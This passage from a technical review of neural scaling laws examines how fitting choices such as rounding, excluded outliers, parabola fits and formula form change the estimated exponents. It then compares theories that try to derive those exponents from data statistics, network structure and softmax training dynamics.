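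Rounding is a simpler problem. Hoffmann's paper rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28. At 10^11 tokens, this multiplies the data term by (10^11)^0.0049, or about 1.13. With Hoffmann's coefficients, the increase is 0.04 nats, about twice the variation between random seeds that Kaplan's team reported. Rounding accounts for most of the misfit that Besiroglu and colleagues first noticed, though the unrounded coefficients still fit significantly worse than the ones they estimated. Recomputing a loss from published coefficients requires an exponent with at least four decimal places.

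The refit has its own weakness, because its β depends heavily on excluding the five outliers among the 245 runs. These runs have very little data for their model size, mostly under 0.4 tokens per parameter, and nobody knows why their losses are so high. Including them raises β to 0.452, a change of more than four times its reported standard error of 0.02. The best ratio of tokens to parameters changes much less, to about 26. But at 10^26 floating-point operations, even the refit without them is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

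### Choosing the runs

Errors in the IsoFLOP method's parabolas can affect the intercept, which sets the best model size at a given budget, or the exponent, which sets how fast that size grows with budget. Czech and colleagues separated these two effects using noise-free simulated data.

When α and β differ, the true loss curve is lopsided, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola misses the true minimum. If the model sizes tested at each budget span the same range relative to the optimum, the estimate is off by the same factor at every budget. This shifts the line through the minima without changing its slope, so the exponent is still correct but the intercept is wrong. With Hoffmann's exponents, the error in the predicted number of tokens is 0.3% when the sizes range from half to twice the optimum, and 5.1% when they range from a sixteenth to sixteen times. If α is three times β, these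 errors grow to 1.7% and 23%.

Testing model sizes that are off-centre by the same factor at every budget also distorts only the intercept. The exponent is distorted when that factor changes with the budget, for example if the sizes are centred on the optimum at the lowest budget but are three times too large at the highest. This drift is often visible in the published plot, where the points at some budgets lie mostly on one side of the minimum. Czech and colleagues saw signs of it in the plots of Hoffmann's paper and two other well-known studies.

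Czech and colleagues also estimated how much compute the parabola method would waste for Llama 3, a family of language models Meta released in 2024. At the budget of its largest model, the method gives an optimal number of training tokens about 60% higher than a direct fit of the additive law to the same runs. Training on that many tokens would waste 6.5% of the compute. When Czech and colleagues removed off-centre points and budgets with hardly any curvature, the two methods gave nearly the same answer.

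A direct fit avoids the parabola but can still fail if the runs cover too few ratios of tokens to parameters. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, explain why. Suppose every model trains on k tokens per parameter, so that D = kN. If α and β are equal, the additive law becomes

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

The data then determine only the sum in brackets, and any split between A and B fits equally well. When the exponents are merely close, there is a unique best fit, but small errors in the loss can change it a lot. The ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature for A and B grows as 1/(α − β)². In the fits to Hoffmann's runs, α and β differ by about 0.02 to 0.11, so this is common for language models.

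Kricheli and colleagues tested how the range of tokens-per-parameter ratios affects a fit, using models of 5 to 77 million parameters. One set of runs used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5. The other crossed 10 model sizes with 12 dataset sizes, which gave ratios from roughly 0.2 to 55. The fit to the narrow set matched its own training runs better, with an R² of 0.985 against 0.953, but the fit to the wide set predicted unseen runs better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. On Wikipedia text, the narrow set gave an allocation exponent of 0.36 and the wide set gave 0.68. The 0.68 isn't necessarily right either, because that fit estimated the irreducible loss as zero.

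The evidence from larger models is mixed. On ten public sets of runs, some with models above a billion parameters, subsets with wide coverage did better in only about half of the comparisons under the study's main criterion. Kricheli and colleagues also screened 24 published designs, and 11 passed. Hoffmann's design, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed comfortably. A design with four ratios between 20 and 200 failed. Most failures were narrow, and they take them as a sign that the split between N and D is weakly determined, not that the whole fit is useless. For a new study, they suggest using two ratios far apart, such as 20 and 400.

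### The formula itself

Two careful fits to the same runs can give different exponents if their formulas differ. The additive law assumes that N and D don't interact, so the slope of the loss in N shouldn't depend on D. Videau and colleagues tested this on the Farseer grid by directly estimating how that slope changes with D. It changed across the whole grid, and extra parameters generally helped more when data were plentiful.

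The coupled law, with its extra power γ, cut the average prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most tests. The additive law still reached an R² of 0.995 on Farseer and 0.992 on SK-Grid for held-out runs inside the grid, so R² alone would not have revealed the problem. Its errors were concentrated where one of N and D is large and the other small, with opposite signs in different corners of the grid. A plot of the errors against N and D is therefore more informative than a single measure of fit.

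The exponents do not carry over from one formula to the other. On SK-Grid, α is 0.34 in the additive law but 0.73 inside the brackets of the coupled law, and β is 0.31 in the first and 0.63 in the second. The coupled law's α and β must be multiplied by γ, which is 0.31 here, before they can be compared with the additive law's loss exponents. The exponent a needs no such correction, because raising the whole sum to a power doesn't move its minimum.

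The choice of formula can also change the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters. On Farseer, the additive law implies an a of about 0.49, so the best ratio stays nearly constant as compute grows. The coupled law implies an a of about 0.56, so the ratio falls. Estimates taken from the slopes of the loss, without assuming either formula, give about 0.57, which favours the coupled law on Farseer. The falling ratio isn't a general result, though, because the coupled law implies a rising ratio on SK-Grid.

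Many papers don't give enough information to make these checks. Li and colleagues found that 15 of the 51 papers they surveyed did not explain how they had counted parameters or training compute. Only 17 provided their models' scores or checkpoints, which a reader needs to refit the law, and 19 supplied analysis code.

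## Whether theories predict the measured exponents

A theory that derived the exponents could help decide between conflicting fits. Most attempts start from a property of the data, such as its dimension or how often its rarer patterns occur. Newer theories start from the network and its training, and some imply the same exponents for almost any text. None has been proved for real language models. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, rigorous results cover linear regression, random-feature models (in which only the last layer learns) and shallow networks, but not transformers.

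### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, begin with the intrinsic dimension d, the number of independent directions in which the data vary. Suppose the data fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A network with N parameters cuts the cube into about N cells and fits a simple function in each, so the side of a cell is N^(−1/d). If the network fits a constant in each cell, its error is proportional to the side. If it fits a linear function, only the curvature is left over, and the error is proportional to the side squared. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, compute piecewise-linear functions. Their squared error therefore falls as the fourth power of the side:

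L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

Cross-entropy follows the same power, because small errors in the predicted probabilities raise the loss in proportion to their square. So α = 4/d for a typical function. This is a lower bound on α, since a function with a simple structure can be easier to approximate.

Sharma and Kaplan first tested this on "student" networks that learned to imitate a random "teacher" network with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated the dimension d from the distances between nearest neighbours in the students' last hidden layer, and it was close to 4/α. In a harder test, they added the outputs of two teachers, one with three inputs and one with six, which had separately given 4/α of 3.3 and 4.9. The measured d of the combination was roughly the sum of the two dimensions, but 4/α stayed near the larger of the two. The theory predicts this, because a network can learn the two parts separately.

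The relation d = 4/α also held quite well for small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. On three other image sets, the power laws themselves were less clear.

For language, Kaplan's α of 0.076 implies a d of about 53, but measuring d from the activations of a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters gave more than 90. These values satisfy the bound but are far from equality. The measurement is also doubtful, because the method is reliable only up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates larger values. The method gave about 7 when all the points came from a single passage of text.

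The result also depends on which exponent is used in the formula. An α of 0.34, typical of the additive fits, implies a d of about 12, so the measured dimension of 90 is nearly eight times the predicted one. With Kaplan's α of 0.076, it is less than twice as large. The larger exponent gives the fairer test, because the theory describes how the loss approaches the entropy of the data, and Kaplan's fit left that constant out. The lower bound on α still holds, but a d of 90 requires only that α be at least 0.044, and almost every published value meets that.

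The image results at least change in the expected direction. The fall in α from 0.24 for 8×8 images to 0.13 for 32×32 images would correspond to a rise in d from 17 to 31. Sharma and Kaplan did not measure d for generative image models, so this rise remains untested.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extended the argument to data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, later published in PNAS. With D training points on a d-dimensional surface, the distance from a new point to its nearest training point shrinks as D^(−1/d), and the same reasoning gives β = 4/d. They call this the resolution-limited regime because the scarce resource, whether parameters or data, limits how finely the network can resolve the surface.

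The second regime described by Bahri and colleagues, the variance-limited one, applies when the growing resource is already plentiful compared with the other. When a small network has far more training examples than parameters, more data only reduces the effect of which examples happened to be in the sample. That effect on the average loss shrinks as 1/D, where D is the number of examples, so the exponent is 1 whatever the data or architecture. Similarly, the loss of a very wide network trained on a small fixed dataset approaches its infinite-width value as 1/width. They found exponents close to 1 in both settings, using networks with about 1,000 parameters for the first and about 100 training examples for the second.

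Published data exponents for language are far below 1, which puts the models in the resolution-limited regime. Kaplan's coupled law contains both regimes, because at fixed N its predicted loss approaches the limit as 1/D when D is large.

For linear models, Bahri and colleagues could calculate the resolution-limited exponent without any geometry. Each eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix measures how much the data vary in one direction. Suppose the i-th largest eigenvalue is i^(−(1+κ)). A model with D examples learns roughly the first D directions, and the remaining ones contribute a loss of

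Σ_{i>D} i^(−(1+κ)) ∝ D^(−κ)

The same holds for N parameters, so α = β = κ. The kernel is the function that measures similarity between data points in such a model. When it is smooth, κ is typically proportional to 1/d, as in the geometric account.

Treating α and β as equal is a reasonable approximation for dense text models. They differ by only 0.02 to 0.03 in the 2024 refit of Hoffmann's runs and in the two newer grids. The approximation fails for the audio models and the sparse multimodal models, although their exponents are suspect for other reasons. Predicting the exponents' values is harder. β closely matched 4/d in the teacher-student experiments of Bahri and colleagues, but the relationship was much less clear on standard image datasets.

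One of their experiments does support the idea that the exponent comes from the inputs. They merged the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader categories and retrained the networks, which changed the loss but not β. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images, by contrast, changed β a lot.

### Power laws in the data

Text consists of discrete tokens with no obvious smooth surface, so other theories start from how often things occur in it. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, in order of how often they are useful. They assume that the k-th quantum in this order is useful for a fraction of examples proportional to k^(−(α+1)). After the network has learned the first n quanta, the reducible loss is the sum over the remaining ones, which is proportional to n^(−α).

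If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and α is the parameter exponent. For data, suppose the network needs some fixed number of relevant examples to learn a quantum. The rarest one it can learn from D examples satisfies D·n^(−(α+1)) = constant, so n grows as D^(1/(1+α)). The reducible loss therefore falls with exponent

β = α/(1+α)

This is always smaller than α. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) obtains the same pair of exponents from a percolation model of the data, in which the power-law distribution of subtasks is derived rather than assumed.

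Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism by training networks on 500 artificial subtasks. In each, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. They set the subtask frequencies so that α should be 0.4, and β therefore 0.29. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, but the average loss across all subtasks roughly followed the predicted power laws, with more noise for parameters than for data.

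The measured pairs from real models fit less well:

| Fit | Measured α | Predicted β | Measured β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, separate fits | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.253 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer grid | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Videau and colleagues, SK-Grid | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
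| Shukor and colleagues, early fusion | 0.301 | 0.231 | 0.335 |
| Manakul and colleagues, audio and text | 0.684 | 0.406 | 0.439 |

The measured β is above the prediction in every row, and in three rows it is above α, which the model rules out. Hoffmann's original fit seemed to support the model because β was below α, but the refit put β above α. The newer text grids agree better with the model, with β below α and 13% to 22% above the prediction. The choice of runs can move β by 0.1, so one miss can't refute the formula, but seven misses in the same direction count against it.

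Michaud and colleagues also looked for quanta in a real language model. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those whose loss gradients pointed in similar directions, assuming that similar gradients mean the model is using the same skill. Many groups were coherent, such as one for continuing numbered sequences. Group size followed a power law in rank with a slope of −1.24. The expected slope was −1.08, based on a parameter exponent of 0.083 that was fitted without a constant. Fitting with a constant nearly doubles the exponent and changes the expected slope to about −1.16. They put the uncertainty of the measured slope at 0.2 or more, so it can't distinguish between the two predictions. They consider their riskiest assumption to be that everything a network learns is discrete, because the loss on most tokens improves gradually.

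Text statistics alone also give a rough prediction. Studies of text compression suggest that the entropy of the first t tokens of a text includes a term that grows as t^0.8. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, put this exponent into the quantization model and got β = 0.2 and α = 0.25, which he noted are far from Kaplan's 0.095 and 0.076. The gap is smaller for fits that include a constant, and under the law with the extra power γ it almost disappears for SK-Grid but not for Farseer. Dębowski doubts that any derivation of this kind can explain the whole spread of published values.

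Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, make a more direct prediction of the data exponent. They need two measurements. The first is how fast the correlation between two tokens falls with the distance n between them, as n^(−c). The second is how fast the next token's entropy approaches its limit as the model sees more preceding tokens, as n^(−h). (The paper's own symbols for c and h are β and γ.)

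The derivation is short. In a sample of D tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about D^(−1/2). A model can detect a correlation at distance n only if n^(−c) exceeds this noise, so the longest useful context grows as D^(1/(2c)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that context, the remaining reducible loss comes from the tokens it cannot yet use, and

β = h/(2c)

The prediction has no adjustable parameters, but it relies on trained models to estimate h. Cagnetta and colleagues used the models' losses at different context lengths because counting every possible context in raw text is impossible. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that h is a property of the data.

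| Text | h | c | Predicted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (children's-style stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

The measured exponents came from transformers trained from scratch on increasing amounts of TinyStories or WikiText, with a fit to the start of each learning curve. The 95% interval for the exponent overlapped the predicted range when the fit used up to 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories, and all 8 points on WikiText. The theory also passed a more demanding check, in which the learning curves for different context lengths n fell onto nearly the same curve after rescaling the loss by n^h and the data by n^(−2c).

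Cagnetta and colleagues report the best quantitative match so far between text statistics and a data exponent, but it covers a small range. The useful context reached only a few tens of tokens, and on WikiText the correlations follow two different power laws, of which they used only the short-distance one. Their rescaling also multiplies the whole loss by n^h without first subtracting a floor. If the fitted learning curves leave out the floor too, the predicted 0.14 and 0.19 should be compared with Kaplan's 0.095 rather than with the higher values from additive fits.

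### Exponents from the network and its training

Neural scaling laws may not require power laws in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 nodes with randomly placed links. Every node has a similar number of links, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially, so the data contain no power laws. The loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. An exponential curve fitted worse, with about 7 times the squared error for parameters and 24 times for data.

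They then moved step by step towards real language, using text generated by increasingly capable models. The parameter exponent fell from 0.98 for text in which each token depends only on the one before it, to 0.55 for text from a one-layer transformer and 0.50 for text from a two-layer one. The data exponent fell much less, from 0.55 to 0.46. So the data affect the exponents, even if scaling laws can arise without power laws in the data.

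The measured exponent also depends on the training setup. On real web text, the average parameter exponent was 0.35 with a standard setup and about 0.5 with maximal update parameterisation, a method for adjusting initial weights and learning rates to a network's width. The two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size, so the comparison does not isolate the method's effect. The difference is still a problem for any theory in which the text alone determines the exponent.

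Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, trace one exponent to softmax, the function that turns a network's output scores into probabilities. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total. To give nearly all the probability to a few tokens, a network has to push its scores far apart. Let z be their spread. When z is large, but still much smaller than the ideal spread, the reducible loss is proportional to 1/z. The gradient is the slope of that curve, so it is proportional to 1/z². Training moves z in proportion to the gradient:

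dz/dt ∝ 1/z², so z ∝ t^(1/3) and the reducible loss ∝ t^(−1/3)

Here t is the sum of the learning rates over all updates so far. The gradient shrinks as the predictions sharpen, so progress slows to a power law. The exponent of 1/3 requires only one assumption about the data, that the correct probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens.

In a one-layer network with 128 outputs, the loss fell almost exponentially when the target probabilities were spread out, and as a power law when they were concentrated. Liu and colleagues also found an exponent near 1/3 after adding layers and after giving the data a power-law structure. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds that softmax functions inside attention, the part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use, can add terms with the same exponent.

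Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, build this into a general hypothesis that current language models share the same exponents, while the data and architecture change only the coefficients. They add two error terms for model size. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere, and the resulting error falls as 1/width. Its layers also make similar small corrections whose errors average out, which leaves an error proportional to 1/depth. Since N is about 12 × width² × depth, the loss for a given N is lowest when width is proportional to depth. Both then grow as N^(1/3), and the model-size part of the loss falls as N^(−1/3).

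When training uses each token once, t is roughly proportional to D, so β is also 1/3. The compute exponent αβ/(α+β) is then 1/6, and the best model size grows as C^0.5, as Hoffmann's team found. The exponents from the refit of Hoffmann's runs are all within about 0.03 of these values.

The time exponent has the strongest evidence. Liu and Gore fitted the exponent instead of fixing it, and found values from 0.31 to 0.37 for four Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. But all four models had the same training data and almost the same design, and each fit included its own constant, which can offset changes in the exponent.

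Support for the width and depth terms is weaker. On the Pythia models, Liu and Gore fitted three coefficients to the final losses of only six models, and they acknowledge that the result is less conclusive. They also fitted Hoffmann's runs and the Farseer grid, but with the exponents fixed at their theoretical values and, for Hoffmann's runs, without the smallest training sets. Good agreement in such a fit shows only that the data are consistent with 1/3. When Videau's team fitted Farseer with free exponents, they got an α below or above 1/3 depending on which runs they used, so that grid doesn't establish whether α is 1/3.

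Other results are harder to reconcile with fixed exponents. The α for images falls as resolution rises, although the models are transformers with the same kind of output. The hypothesis concerns language models, and pixel values may be too unpredictable for the softmax argument, but that would not explain why the model-size exponent changes. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) studied a simple model that uses fixed random vectors to predict each token from the previous one. The effect of its width depends on how quickly word frequencies fall from common to rare words, and the predicted curves closely match experiments on two text collections.

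Liu and Gore suggest that the theories may apply to different stages of training. In their account, a model's predictions are spread out early on, softmax has little effect, and the exponent depends on the data, as with the 0.14 to 0.19 reported by Cagnetta's team. Later, the predictions would become concentrated and the exponent would rise to 1/3. They do not test this by tracking a single model from one exponent to the other.

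The two results may also describe different bottlenecks. Cagnetta's experiments gave the models enough parameters and compute that only the amount of text limited them, whereas the 1/3 law describes the number and size of training updates. The two bottlenecks are hard to tell apart in ordinary training, where every update uses new text. Training repeatedly on the same text would separate them, because if updates are the bottleneck, as Liu and Gore argue, the loss should keep falling for a while, provided the original dataset is large and varied enough.
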